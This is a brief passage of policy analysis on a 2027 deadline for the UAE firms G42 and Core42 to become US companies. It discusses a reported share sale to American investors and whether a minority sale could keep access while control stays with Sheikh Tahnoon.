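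Washington's next chance to set terms for G42 and Core42 comes in April 2027, when they must become US companies or apply again. The rule doesn't define "US company". G42 is considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). If a minority sale and a new headquarters were enough to qualify, G42 could keep its access while Sheikh Tahnoon kept control.
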